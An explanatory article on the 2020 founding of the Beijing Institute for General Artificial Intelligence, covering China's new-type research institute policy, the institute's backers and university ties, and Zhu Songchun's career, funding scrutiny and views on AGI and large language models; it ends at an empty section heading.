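# The Founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020

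## China's new-type research institutes before 2020

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI, 北京通用人工智能研究院) is a non-profit research institute in Haidian, the university district in north-west Beijing. It was founded in 2020 with the computer-vision researcher Zhu Songchun as its head. According to Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the Beijing city government and China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) backed the institute.

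Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal in the institute's name, means software that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks. The definition is loose because it does not specify which tasks count or which humans to compare against. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Many researchers expect AGI to develop from these models, but AGI is a level of ability, and large language models are one kind of system that might reach it.

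BIGAI is what Chinese officials call a new-type research and development institution (新型研发机构, "new-style" in some translations). Local governments had been founding such institutions for more than two decades before the national government defined them in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*, issued on 12 September 2019.

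### What the ministry's definition covers

MOST defines a new-type institution as an independent legal entity that mainly carries out scientific research, technological innovation and R&D services. It should have several kinds of investor, modern management, market-style operation and flexible employment. It can register in any of three legal forms:

- A private non-enterprise unit, also called a social service institution. This is roughly what other countries call a non-profit. It has to spend its profits mainly on its own running and research, it cannot pay dividends to its funders, and it can qualify for tax relief.
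- A public institution (事业单位), the usual form for Chinese universities, hospitals and research institutes. A government department creates and leads it, though its employees are not civil servants.
- A company. MOST encourages these companies to reinvest their profits but does not oblige them to. They can deduct extra research spending from taxable income and apply for the tax status of a high-tech enterprise.

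The second form doesn't fit well with how people outside China often describe the category. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the ministry's text in 2025. In its introduction, CSET described new-type institutions as "not state-run", but it explained in a footnote that government departments create and lead public institutions. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether the state runs a given institute. To tell, one needs to know how the institute registered and, preferably, who sits on its board.

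The conditions for qualifying are undemanding. A candidate needs separate legal personality and sound internal controls. Its main work has to be basic or applied research, shared industrial technology, the transfer of results into practical use, or R&D services. It also needs suitable facilities, a reasonably stable team with strong research ability, and "relatively stable sources of income". MOST says this income comes mainly from investment by the funders, earnings from technology and consulting, government purchases of services, and research grants. It sets no minimum for the private share. An institute funded by a city government, with public agencies as customers and grants from national programmes, could meet the income condition without any private money, although it would fit poorly with the wording about varied investors.

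Under MOST's rules, whoever organises an institution is responsible for it, and whoever establishes it can dissolve it. The supervising body or funder must support the institution's management and research and keep it from drifting into other lines of business. If an institution has several investors, MOST expects it to have a board of funders, outside experts and the institution's own representatives. The board chooses the president, amends the articles of association and reviews the budget, pay arrangements and annual plan. The president is usually the legal representative, runs the research and daily business, and answers to the board. An advisory committee advises on strategy, major scientific questions and ethics.

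MOST also tells new-type institutions to set up Communist Party organisations, which form a second line of authority. These are to strengthen "political guidance" and make sure that the Party's leadership takes full effect. The guidelines include no procedure for settling disagreements between a Party organisation and a president, so the president's "full responsibility" for research may be limited in practice.

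The rules on staff and research are much looser. An institution chooses its own research topics, forms and dissolves teams as needed, recruits openly and pays market salaries tied to performance. University researchers can work for it part time under contract, so a new institute can draw on nearby campuses without requiring anyone to resign. Researchers can also profit from their inventions through shares, stock options or a cut of a project's income, even at non-profit institutes, whose funders may not take dividends. According to CSET's introduction, personal profit gives researchers a motive to turn breakthroughs into commercial products, which state-run laboratories had struggled to do.

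### How it differs from a state laboratory or a university institute

A university institute has no separate existence of this kind. Under Peking University's 2018 trial rules for its standing research institutes (*北京大学实体研究机构管理办法（试行）*), the university approves each institute, gives it the Peking University name and treats it as part of its own system of teaching and research. The city's "Beijing Laboratories" are similar. The Beijing Municipal Education Commission's rules on running and financing them (*北京实验室建设运行和经费管理办法*), which date from 2021 or later, make the host university responsible for building and operating each laboratory, though its researchers may still have plenty of scientific freedom. The money comes from the city budget.

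An ordinary state research institute often has its own legal personality but usually lacks control over posts. Chinese public institutions traditionally work within a state staffing system (事业编制), in which the authorities approve a fixed number of permanent positions. In *Policies and Measures for Deepening the Reform* (2019), a package of thirty measures from October of that year, the Beijing Municipal People's Government promised existing research institutions more freedom to choose employees "within the approved establishment", that is, within the quota. It promised new-type institutions autonomy in hiring, awarding professional titles, spending and managing operations, and mentioned no quota for them. It also promised a negative list for government research money, which would specify forbidden uses instead of permitted ones.

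How closely practice matches this probably varies by place. The best description is of Guangdong, the southern province that pioneered the form. *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes* (Conlé, 2024) reports that even the institutes registered there as public institutions are outside the state staffing system and have no guaranteed state funding. The point about funding does not apply as well to Beijing, where stable public money has been part of the attraction.

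### Legal independence and public money

A legally independent institute can sign contracts, employ people and answer for its obligations in its own name, but it can still be funded by government. MOST allows local governments to supply new-type institutions with buildings, equipment, staff housing and operating funds, and encourages them to use central government grants for this support. The institutions can also compete for national research programmes. Local governments may evaluate the institutions' performance and adjust their support accordingly.

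A government that pays in this way can influence an institute without changing its legal status, by sitting on the board, reviewing the budget, setting the terms of a grant, or declining to renew one. Conlé describes a gentler approach in Guangdong, where local governments set up laboratories, incubators and technical service centres jointly with the institutes and use these to nudge them towards local development goals. Conlé nonetheless finds that all the institutes work with some degree of separation from government. An institute may be free to choose its scientists and methods but still have very little freedom to displease its main funder.

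The National Institute of Biological Sciences, Beijing (NIBS) is the clearest example in the capital. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved it in May 2001, and it formally opened on 9 December 2005. According to the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Three-year Preparation Lays Solid Foundation for Beijing Life Science Research Institute* (2005), which translates the institute's Chinese name literally, NIBS was meant to attract outstanding overseas Chinese scientists back to China and raise the level of Chinese life science. Recruiting from abroad was thus part of the model in Beijing almost twenty years before BIGAI was founded.

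The fullest account of how NIBS works comes from TIMBR, the biomedical institute that NIBS and Tsinghua University founded in 2018. A director runs NIBS under a governing board made up almost entirely of state bodies, including MOST, the National Development and Reform Commission, the education and health ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national science foundation and the city of Beijing. This list probably describes the early board, since China abolished its Ministry of Health in 2013. In 2018 the chairman was Yin Hejun, then a vice mayor of Beijing.

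The scientists have considerable freedom under the board. Each principal investigator, the head of a research group, chooses a field, receives stable funding and faces no evaluation during a five-year appointment. A committee of Chinese and foreign scientists then assesses the work, and the director decides whether to renew the appointment. TIMBR counted 644 papers led by the institute's researchers by the end of 2022, 51 of them in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*. These figures, which are the institute's own, show that an institute with many ministries on its board can do productive basic research, though they don't show what the same scientists would have done in an ordinary laboratory with the same money.

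### How Beijing used the form

The Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) presents NIBS as the first institution of this type in the city. Conlé identifies the first in China as a research institute that the Shenzhen government and Tsinghua University founded in 1995. Shenzhen had factories but few scientists, so it used the form to bring in expertise for local industry. Beijing already had universities, and its new-type institutions concentrate on basic research in fields such as quantum technology, brain science and AI. The city offers them long-term support and freedom over research directions and spending. It evaluates their work against agreed milestones over a long cycle, which suits research that may have nothing to publish in its second year.

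Beijing has also given the new-type title to few institutions. The city counted ten in May 2026, while Guangdong's provincial authorities had recognised 277 by June 2023, including research centres inside commercial firms. Yang (2026), in *Beijing holds news conference highlighting latest scientific efforts*, gives the same figure of ten, alongside 145 national key laboratories and more than 400 city-level ones. New-type institutions are therefore a small and favoured part of the capital's research system. Neither count comes with a full list of names.

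City policy used the category well before MOST defined it nationally. In March 2018, China Daily's *Beijing launches new measures to attract overseas talent* (2018) reported that new R&D organisations, along with public institutions and state-owned enterprises, could offer specially created posts to overseas specialists. The thirty measures of October 2019 made a broader promise of autonomy and included a plan to build "a number of world-class new R&D institutions". The city also wanted these institutions to train graduate students jointly with universities, and hoped companies would help found them and so put more money into basic research.

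Much of this later became law. In January 2024 Beijing's legislature passed a regulation under which, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's summary (2024), new-type institutions should have flexible arrangements for recruitment, spending and intellectual property, and may accept donations. An earlier draft for public comment, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京国际科技创新中心建设条例*, was more explicit about leadership, stating that a scientist of strategic importance should head each institution. This wording comes from a draft written after BIGAI's founding, but it fits an approach in which the city finds a prominent scientist and builds an institute around that person.

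For AI, the immediate precedent was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a separate organisation easily confused with BIGAI. It opened on 14 November 2018 with Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, as its first dean. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018) places it after new institutes for brain research and quantum information, all directed and supported by the city and Haidian governments. The minister of science and technology and the mayor of Beijing attended the opening.

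Accounts differ on who founded BAAI. The Beijing Municipal Government credits the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, credits MOST and the city government. The minister's presence at the opening might explain the difference. A ministry's "backing" for such an institute can mean money, formal approval or attendance at the ceremony.

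BAAI also had backers outside government. DigiChina lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi. BAAI's best-known early programme paid individual researchers. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported that each scholar would receive more than 500,000 yuan (about 74,800 US dollars) a year, so a full intake of 100 would cost over 50 million yuan annually. By January 2020 BAAI had chosen 65 scholars, only four of whom worked in the private sector. They could pursue any AI project that was not on an unpublished negative list. DigiChina described the strategy as giving experts space and money and letting them do the rest within certain limits.

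Haidian District offered its own funding for AI under the Haidian District People's Government's *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The measures took effect on 17 May 2019, although the English version seems to have gone online only in June 2020. Under the first measure, the district would support leading scientists and their teams, including those at new R&D institutions. It offered up to 200 million yuan (about 29 million US dollars at the time) to institutions and teams that made major breakthroughs, and would decide each case separately. Most of the other grants in the package were capped at 10 million yuan or less. The document covers only planned support and does not record who received grants or how much they received.

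The district also planned a two-billion-yuan fund with BAAI for scientists starting companies, at least a million square metres of industrial space, and a centre for original AI research by the west gate of Peking University. Winners of prizes such as the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, could apply on the same terms as the breakthrough teams.

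## What official documents say about the institute's creation

On 24 September 2020, Zhu Songchun attended a meeting at Peking University as the new dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university had announced this institute, which is separate from BIGAI, in April 2019. *Professor Zhu Song-Chun appointed dean of PKU Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (Bai, 2020), the university's report on the meeting, doesn't mention BIGAI. The closest it comes is Zhu's promise to act as a bridge to other universities and pool resources for AI.

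The next day, a Friday, the university issued a statement that did name the new institute. *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US* (2020), a South China Morning Post article reposted on Peking University's website, summarises the statement. The university planned to set up a "new and separate" institute jointly with the city, the central government and other top universities, and Zhu would take part. According to the newspaper, the statement gave no further details.

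In late September 2020, BIGAI was still a plan. In its 2026 brochure, BIGAI writes that Zhu returned to China in September 2020 to create the institute, so that date marks his return, not the founding. The month is slightly uncertain because a speaker who appears to be Zhu puts the return in October in Chongqing Keji Bao (2021), a science and technology newspaper. The meeting on 24 September makes September more likely.

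CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* dates the institute's creation to "late 2020" without linking it to a specific day or event. CSET's executive summary gives only the year. Both dates are consistent with a founding in the last three months of 2020.

Zhu's visible activity over the following months was mostly at the universities. In January 2021 Peking University set up the Tong Class, an undergraduate AGI programme that Zhu leads there and at Tsinghua. When Chongqing Keji Bao introduced Zhu in a report on the programme that May, it listed his posts at the two universities but not BIGAI. By July 2022 Peking University had published a full description of BIGAI, covering its research directions, internal structure and job openings.

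### Registration and legal form

A new-type institution has to be an independent legal entity, so BIGAI must have registered at some point. BIGAI's brochure and Peking University's descriptions of the institute do not include the registration date, legal form or supervising body. No registry entry or approval document for BIGAI has been found, though both may well exist.

The gap is a little odd, because the same documents give these details for neighbouring organisations. In a recruitment document whose file name dates it to December 2023, Peking University describes its AI institute in Wuhan as a public institution that it founded with the Wuhan government and a local development zone. The entry for BIGAI, about a page earlier, does not give this information. In its brochure, BIGAI also promotes a membership society for AGI researchers, and says that the city's civil affairs bureau approved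 the society and the Beijing Association for Science and Technology supervises it.

BIGAI and Peking University both call the institute non-profit, so it is unlikely to be a company. MOST allows two other forms, a private non-enterprise unit and a public institution. The term "non-profit" could apply to either, so it doesn't show which one BIGAI is, and therefore whether a government department leads it.

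### Backers and money

In 2020 Peking University referred only to the city and "the central government". Later accounts name particular bodies but differ on which ones.

Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (July 2022) lists the Beijing municipal government and MOST as supporters, and Peking and Tsinghua universities as collaborators. The university's 2023 page of the same title gives the same list, as does the World Robot Conference's undated exhibitor profile, also of that title. The profile's wording is almost identical to the 2023 page's, so it adds no independent evidence.

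The Chinese accounts are fuller than the English pages, which leave out the city's Party committee, the body senior to the city government. In the recruitment document, Peking University wrote that the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission had promoted BIGAI's founding under the guidance of the city's Party committee and government, and that the city, MOST and the Ministry of Education jointly supported it. *北京通用人工智能研究院与哈尔滨工业大学2025年联合培养博士生专项计划（“通计划”）招生简介*, Harbin Institute of Technology's notice for a joint doctoral programme, has the same wording. BIGAI listed the same three supporters in its 2026 brochure.

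The Ministry of Education is therefore not a late addition. Johnson also names it, citing a Peking University page dated 15 March 2023, two days before the date on the English page that omits the ministry. If the earlier page did include it, the university published both lists in the same week, and they probably differ because one writer included more detail than the other.

Whether the ministry helped in 2020 is harder to establish. In the brochure's opening letter, Zhu writes that the city and both ministries strongly supported the institute's formation. But he wrote this as a founder thanking official supporters almost six years later, and the only specific contribution from the ministry that BIGAI describes is to a doctoral programme launched in 2023.

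Some English descriptions name no government backer. BIGAI's *About Us* describes the institute as "affiliated with" Peking University, Tsinghua and other academic institutions, and China Daily's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes it as "powered by" them. Someone who read only these would think BIGAI was a university offshoot. The omission could be tact towards foreign readers or just brevity. Peking University's English pages mention the state backers, so there was no consistent effort to hide them.

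Peking University's account of who founded BIGAI has also changed. In September 2020 the university described itself as working with government to set up the institute, and said Zhu would be involved. By 2022 it was calling Zhu the founder. Both accounts can be true if the city and the university built the institute around a scientist they had chosen, but the university's role is smaller in the later one than it claimed in 2020.

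It is also unclear what the backing consisted of. In the brochure, BIGAI describes itself as "approved for construction" (获批建设) with the science commission's support, but does not say who approved it. The older wording, in which the commission "promoted the founding" (推动成立), sounds more like taking the initiative. In both versions, the commission seems to have been the city department most closely involved, which makes it a plausible supervising body, but neither phrase establishes that it was one.

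The official documents contain even less about money. The word for support in the Chinese accounts, 扶持, can cover grants, premises, favourable policies or a mixture. None of the accounts includes a budget, a founding grant or a breakdown of what each backer paid, and no primary source for a budget has been found. The closest evidence is the notice from Harbin Institute of Technology, which lists national and local science programmes and natural science funds among the channels for BIGAI's research. Some public grant money was therefore probably reaching its projects by 2025, but the notice does not show how much the city spent on opening the institute or whether MOST contributed anything to it directly.

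The large sums in the brochure, including more than a billion yuan raised by a single company, are investments in businesses that BIGAI promotes there, not funding for the institute itself.

### The building on Yiheyuan Road

BIGAI is in the Future Science and Technology Building (未来科技大厦) in Haidian. According to the brochure, the building used to be Silicon Valley Computer City, one of the first specialist electronics markets in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Many people first encountered a computer there, or bought the parts to build one.

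Other descriptions of BIGAI give the address as 2 Yiheyuan Road, which is the same place. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Future Technology Building*, a property listing, describes a 19-storey building of that name at 2 Yiheyuan Road, reserved for high-tech companies in fields such as AI and information technology. Peking University's recruitment document gives both the road and the building's Chinese name. The university's English page from July 2022 has "Yiyuan Road", evidently a mistake.

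Peking University's School of Artificial Intelligence lists its address as 5 Yiheyuan Road, so a researcher who works at both the school and the institute has a short trip between them. Tsinghua is also nearby.

The page from July 2022 is the earliest of these documents to place BIGAI in the building. None of them records when the institute moved in, where its staff worked before that, or who pays for the space. Knowing who pays would help explain how the institute is funded, since MOST lets local governments provide new-type institutions with premises and Haidian had promised a great deal of floor space for AI in 2019.

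### Ties to the two universities

Peking University called the planned institute "separate" in 2020, but in the recruitment document it counts BIGAI among its "off-campus extension" research institutes (校外延伸科研机构), together with the one in Wuhan. CSET describes BIGAI as "amalgamated operationally" with the AI centres of both Peking and Tsinghua universities.

CSET's description is well supported in the case of Peking University. Zhu runs both BIGAI and the university's AI institute, which has a general AI section with six research centres. These cover computer vision, language, cognition and common-sense reasoning, robotics, machine learning, and multi-agent systems (groups of AI programs that cooperate or compete). Six of BIGAI's seven research directions in 2022 were the same subjects under slightly different names, and the seventh was simulation and interaction. The university also advertised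 BIGAI's research jobs in the same document as its own academic posts, although BIGAI applicants had a separate contact address.

The two organisations also share a national key laboratory, which MOST approved. It works on "cross-media" AI, meaning systems that combine sight, sound and language. The university dates the approval to 2022, and Peking University's *National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is dated December of that year. BIGAI dates the laboratory's creation to 2023. The laboratory most likely started work some months after the approval.

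The documents show fewer ties between BIGAI and Tsinghua. Tsinghua's Department of Automation hosts its half of the Tong Class and runs a city-level key laboratory with BIGAI for embodied AI, the kind that controls a robot or another physical body. Both links run through that one department, and the documents show no overlap comparable to the one with Peking University's research centres.

None of this makes BIGAI a legal part of either university. Its doctoral programme with Harbin Institute of Technology gives some idea of how BIGAI and a partner university divide responsibilities. Harbin planned to admit six students for 2025. Each would have one supervisor from the university and one from BIGAI, and would normally spend at least two years at BIGAI on research and the thesis. BIGAI has to agree to the thesis topic, which must fit its research plans, but the university enrols the students,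 collects their fees and awards their degrees. Peking and Tsinghua may have agreed different terms with BIGAI.

### The division of work

In its 2026 brochure, BIGAI presents its ties to universities and companies as deliberate and calls the arrangement a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). Johnson explains this Party phrase as mobilising state institutions, elite laboratories and firms together.

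Under this scheme, universities are responsible for original research. Professors lead groups of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who explore freely within an overall research plan. BIGAI builds the shared platforms and integrates separate lines of research into complete AGI systems. A professor's work on how a machine could infer what a person wants, for instance, might become one component of a BIGAI agent. Joint laboratories with leading companies then work on putting the results to use and meeting major national needs.

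BIGAI's structure doesn't fit the scheme very neatly. According to Peking University, the institute had two centres in 2022. The Advanced Technology Center was developing an operating system and a programming language for AGI, which is the kind of integration work the brochure describes. The Frontier Research Center was looking for a unified theory of AI, which the scheme would leave to the universities. Because one person is in charge on both sides and their lists of subjects are nearly the same, it may often be hard to tell whether a piece of research is the university's or BIGAI's.

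BIGAI lists China Southern Power Grid, China Telecom and China Tower, which runs mobile phone masts, among the organisations using its systems. It doesn't say which of these projects came out of joint laboratories.

The scheme comes from a later account. In September 2020, Peking University mentioned collaboration with other universities, and Zhu talked about linking them and pooling resources, but there is no record of either assigning integration to BIGAI or application to companies at that time. Zhu may have had the whole arrangement in mind from the start or worked it out once the institute was running.

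## What Zhu Songchun's record and statements show about his move and the mission

Zhu had lived in the United States for 28 years when he moved to Beijing in 2020. He came in 1992 to study at Harvard, joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002 and stayed there for 18 years. Some accounts mistakenly say he spent all 28 years at UCLA.

### A career in computer vision

Zhu was born in 1968 in Ezhou, Hubei province, and studied at the University of Science and Technology of China before going to Harvard. In *Teaching computers to see*, a profile published by UCLA (DeRose, 2017), he said his interest in AI began when he was a student and a computer competed in a regional chess championship. He later decided that chess was the wrong problem. He said such symbolic tasks are "completely disconnected from reality" and that the harder challenge was to teach a computer to see, which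 most people do without effort.

Zhu completed his Harvard doctorate in 1996 under David Mumford, a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal. After short periods at Stanford and Ohio State, he took a joint post in statistics and computer science at UCLA. In 2003 he and several colleagues won the Marr Prize, the highest honour in computer vision, for work on image parsing, which breaks a picture down into parts such as faces, lettering and patches of texture, much as a grammar breaks down a sentence.

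Chinese accounts sometimes overstate Zhu's Marr Prize record. Peking University's spring 2021 article *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* says he reached the prize three times, using a verb (问鼎) that most readers would take to mean winning. He won it once and received honorary nominations in 1999 and 2007.

In 2005 Zhu founded the Lotus Hill Institute, a non-profit research centre in Ezhou. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave UCLA $33,000 for a workshop there that September, according to Grantome's copy of the grant record, *U.S.-China Workshop on Computer Vision* (2005). American and Chinese researchers were to agree on a common format for about 100,000 images, which people would divide into parts by hand. Zhu now criticises AI's dependence on big data, but he was among those who worked early on to supply it.

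Zhu describes the change himself in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), which reproduces a feature from the journal *Science*. He says he came to realise that large datasets and particular machine-learning models were not enough for true intelligence. According to a note at the end, BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article. Its claims, including that Lotus Hill built the world's first large-scale annotated image dataset, are therefore best read as BIGAI's own, despite the journal's name.

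### American research money and the later inquiry

Much of Zhu's work at UCLA drew on US military research funding. In 2015 the Office of Naval Research chose a UCLA-led project on how machines could understand scenes and events. The University of Glasgow's *Funding for research to improve robots’ ability to recognise surroundings* lists nine partner universities in the US and Britain. The project was one of 22 awards worth £149 million in total over five years, averaging just under £7 million each. BIGAI says Zhu led two large multi-university projects at UCLA, and this was probably one of them.

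The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, also paid for work on explainable AI, systems that can give people reasons for what they do. DARPA slides on a National Academies website list UCLA among the programme's eleven developers. In 2019 Zhu's team published a paper on how robots could earn people's trust by explaining their behaviour during complex tasks.

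These records show that the funding existed, but they don't give a total for his career. The usual figure, at least $30 million, comes from a November 2023 *Newsweek* investigation. The Republican chairs of two US House committees relied on it when they opened an inquiry in January 2024. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) announced requests for documents from UCLA, the NSF and the Defense Department. It also cited *Newsweek*'s finding that the Office of Naval Research had awarded $1.2 million in 2021, after Zhu had left, to a project he had once led.

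The Washington Times (2024) wrote that Zhu "collected" the $30 million. That is misleading, since the money was for research projects, at least one of which involved ten universities. The 2021 award also doesn't show that American money went to Beijing with Zhu, because a large project can continue under someone else after its leader leaves.

The lawmakers mainly complained that the agencies had ignored warning signs. They said Zhu joined the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme for recruiting scientists from abroad, in 2010. They also cited *Newsweek*'s findings that he had set up a "parallel institute" near Wuhan and taken a post at a Beijing university that supports military research. The institute is presumably Lotus Hill. If so, the NSF had known about it since at least 2005, when it paid for the workshop.

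Rules on talent programmes have tightened since then. *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that concern in Congress began to build in 2019, and that a legal bar on funding members of "malign" programmes was due to start only in August 2024. For the earlier period, it matters more whether Zhu told UCLA and his funders about his Chinese posts, but none of these accounts establishes whether he did.

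The NSF told *Newsweek* that it learned of risks from Zhu's foreign affiliations "near the end range" of his funding. The Defense Department replied that the grants involved many researchers and that international collaboration had benefits. When *The Washington Times* asked about the inquiry, UCLA did not respond and the Pentagon declined to answer. An NSF official said the agency could identify talent-plan memberships that researchers had not disclosed, but did not say whether Zhu's was among them. The coverage includes no reply from Zhu.

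William Hannas, a CSET analyst formerly at the CIA, told *Newsweek* that the US does not "embargo basic science in any field". Zhu was free to use elsewhere whatever he learned from openly published research at UCLA.

### The reasons he gave in September 2020

Zhu's stated reasons for the move explain why he chose Peking University over Tsinghua, but not why he left Los Angeles or why he did so in 2020. In the article that Peking University reposted, he said he had long-standing friends and research partners at both universities, but that Peking's strength in the humanities and social sciences had attracted him. He said the development of AI could not be separated from "philosophical exploration".

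He also didn't explain his move in his remarks at the university meeting that month. According to Bai, he thanked Peking University, recalled decades of exchanges with its staff, and promised to work on major scientific challenges and train new researchers. He did not mention American politics, the scrutiny of Chinese-born scientists, salary or family. Any of these could have mattered, but there is no good evidence that any one of them was his motive.

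A month earlier, the university had appointed Harry Shum, Microsoft's former head of AI research and an old acquaintance of Zhu's, to chair the academic committee of the same AI institute.

Zhu was probably not just being polite to his hosts when he made the remark about philosophy, because he has kept returning to the subject. In the *Science* feature, he cites the school of the Ming-dynasty thinker Wang Yangming, which he summarises as the view that the reality we see comes from how our minds perceive. He told Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview translated by CSET, that intelligence works by "subjective idealism". He means that an intelligent system should interpret the world through its own goals and expectations, as well as respond to incoming data.

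### The three parts of the mission

On its website, BIGAI says its mission is to search for "a unified theory of artificial intelligence" and use it to build general agents for "lifting humanity". The page has no date, and the wording may be later than 2020. The Chinese version expresses "lifting humanity" more clearly, as improving the well-being of all humanity.

AI researchers have long worked in separate fields, such as vision, language and robotics, each with its own methods. A unified theory would describe all of them in one mathematical framework. Zhu's proposal is called CUV, after its three components:

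- C is the cognitive architecture, the process by which an agent reasons, learns and decides.
- U is a set of "potential functions", which represent its ability to understand its surroundings and act on them.
- V is a set of "value functions", which supply its motives.

In an example that BIGAI uses in its own testing, an agent comes across a baby crying on the floor. The agent needs U to recognise the crying and walk over, and V to make comforting the baby matter more than what it was doing before. C connects the two and produces a decision. Zhu treats every possible agent as a point in the space that these components define, which lets him describe learning as movement through that space. Almost any agent would fit somewhere in such a space, so the scheme's usefulness depends on whether it helps anyone build a better agent.

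An agent here is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them. Zhu told Yuan that a general agent must be able to complete unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance. He said it must also find tasks for itself, seeing "what needs to be done", and make decisions driven by its own values.

Zhu's definition of AGI differs a good deal from the usual one, which concerns only how well a system performs. A program that outdid people at nearly every job would meet the usual definition even if it always waited for instructions, but it would not meet his. His definition also allows BIGAI to describe Tong Tong, a simulated little girl, as the world's first AGI agent, though she can do far less than an adult. Some of the disagreement over who is close to AGI therefore comes from defining the term differently.

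Tong Tong's development best shows what BIGAI means by generality. Her world began as a tabletop with toys, which she learned to pick up and stack, according to Zhu's remarks transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. The researchers then gave her a room to move around in, a three-bedroom apartment, a family with a younger brother, and a kindergarten. More recently she has lived in a simulated town, where one task required her to go back and forth between different kinds of people to find out who was responsible for a troublesome cat.

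The promise of human benefit is the vaguest part of the mission. In a June 2026 speech, Zhu said that technology should free people from repetitive work, not replace them (Zhu, 2026, *朱松纯：科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩*). He described uses in elderly care and education, and a simulator that models a city district from data on about a million residents to help with traffic and evacuations. He also warned that intelligent agents could take over both factory and office jobs, so he does not assume that the technology will benefit people automatically.

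Zhu also presents safety as a benefit of his approach. At a 2023 conference, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how people could keep AGI agents in check. Zhu compared the problem to controlling robots, which engineers first confine to a cage and then gradually allow more freedom. He argued that an explicit architecture would make an agent easier to understand and therefore to control. That is an advantage if the architecture works, but knowing how an agent represents its values doesn't settle whose values it should have.

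*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI with built-in values would appeal to Chinese leaders who fear that large language models could undermine Party rule. This is the paper's interpretation of the politics. The statements it quotes from Zhu are about human values, trust, and whether AI is reliable enough for important parts of the economy.

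### Small data, big task

The idea behind BIGAI's approach is older than the institute. In 2016 Zhu complained to the Daily Bruin, UCLA's student newspaper, that current machine learning was "very much like a black box". *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Yixin Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the idea from just before his move. The paper came from his UCLA group and a collaborator at MIT, with Zhu Songchun as last author. It described deep learning as a "big data for small tasks" approach, in which researchers used huge amounts of data to train a system for one narrow job, such as sorting images into categories. It called for the reverse, a single system with enough common sense to do many different tasks from little data.

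"Dark" in the title refers to what a camera can't record directly. A photograph of a kitchen shows a kettle, but not that the water is hot, that the kettle would fall if someone pushed it off the counter, or that the person reaching for it wants tea. People infer all this at once. Zhu's group believed that a machine with the same grasp of physics, causes and intentions would need far fewer training examples.

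Zhu explains the approach by contrasting a parrot, which can imitate many words, with a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the real world. For example, a crow that sees food at the bottom of a narrow tube wants the food, so nobody has to set it a goal. It has to work out that its beak is too short and that a twig might reach. It may fail a few times, but it doesn't need a million labelled pictures to learn from. The crow has met few tubes before, so it has little data for a big task that combines sight, causal reasoning, planning and movement.

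The comparison is a little unfair to machines. Evolution has shaped the crow's brain over millions of years, so the crow draws on a great deal of inherited structure in its handful of attempts. An AI system needs an equivalent, which BIGAI aims to provide by building in values and causal understanding. This shifts much of the work from collecting data to designing the agent, and it is far from obvious that designers can do this well enough.

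The meaning of "small task" has also changed. In the 2020 paper it meant a narrow job, and the criticism was that each system could do only one. That criticism doesn't fit a large language model, which can translate, write code and answer questions. Hannas and colleagues instead explain the small task as predicting the next word, the exercise developers use to train these models.

### His case against large language models

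Zhu probably began arguing that large language models were a dead end only after he founded BIGAI, although Hannas and colleagues write that he founded it on that premise. His group's 2020 paper criticized data-hungry deep learning in general. According to Xiaojing (2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an interview for Tencent's technology news service, he began repeatedly warning about language models when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

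By early 2024 he was comparing China's progress with such models to climbing Everest when the goal was to reach the moon. He said the models were impossible to interpret, might leak data, had no cognitive architecture, and lacked causal and mathematical reasoning. In July 2026 he told Xiaojing that they were useful for writing and coding, but that this did not make them AGI. He compared feeding them more data to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance without teaching the student to think.

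Zhu also speaks in more national terms than he did in 2020. In his reported remarks that September, he talked about research, students and cooperation between universities. In January 2025, he told Yuan that China should create "world-class technology through Chinese thought" and resist a story about AI that favoured the United States. In a conference speech in July 2026, he described the AI boom as a joint production of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. He may have held these views in 2020, but his statements from that year don't show it.

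The claim about mathematics has not held up, as large language models have since helped settle major open problems in the field. Computer vision, Zhu's old subject, has proved harder for the models, which still get some visual questions wrong that people find easy. His objection that the models have no goals or values of their own is harder to test, because a high test score doesn't show why a system acts as it does.

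OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are still investing heavily in large models, and Xiaojing asks whether Zhu's alternative is foresight or an unproven academic bet. BIGAI has produced nothing comparable to the mathematical results. By its own team's measure, Tong Tong had reached the level of a five- or six-year-old child in some cognitive and behavioural abilities by the summer of 2026.

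## What outside analysts and staff records show about early recruitment

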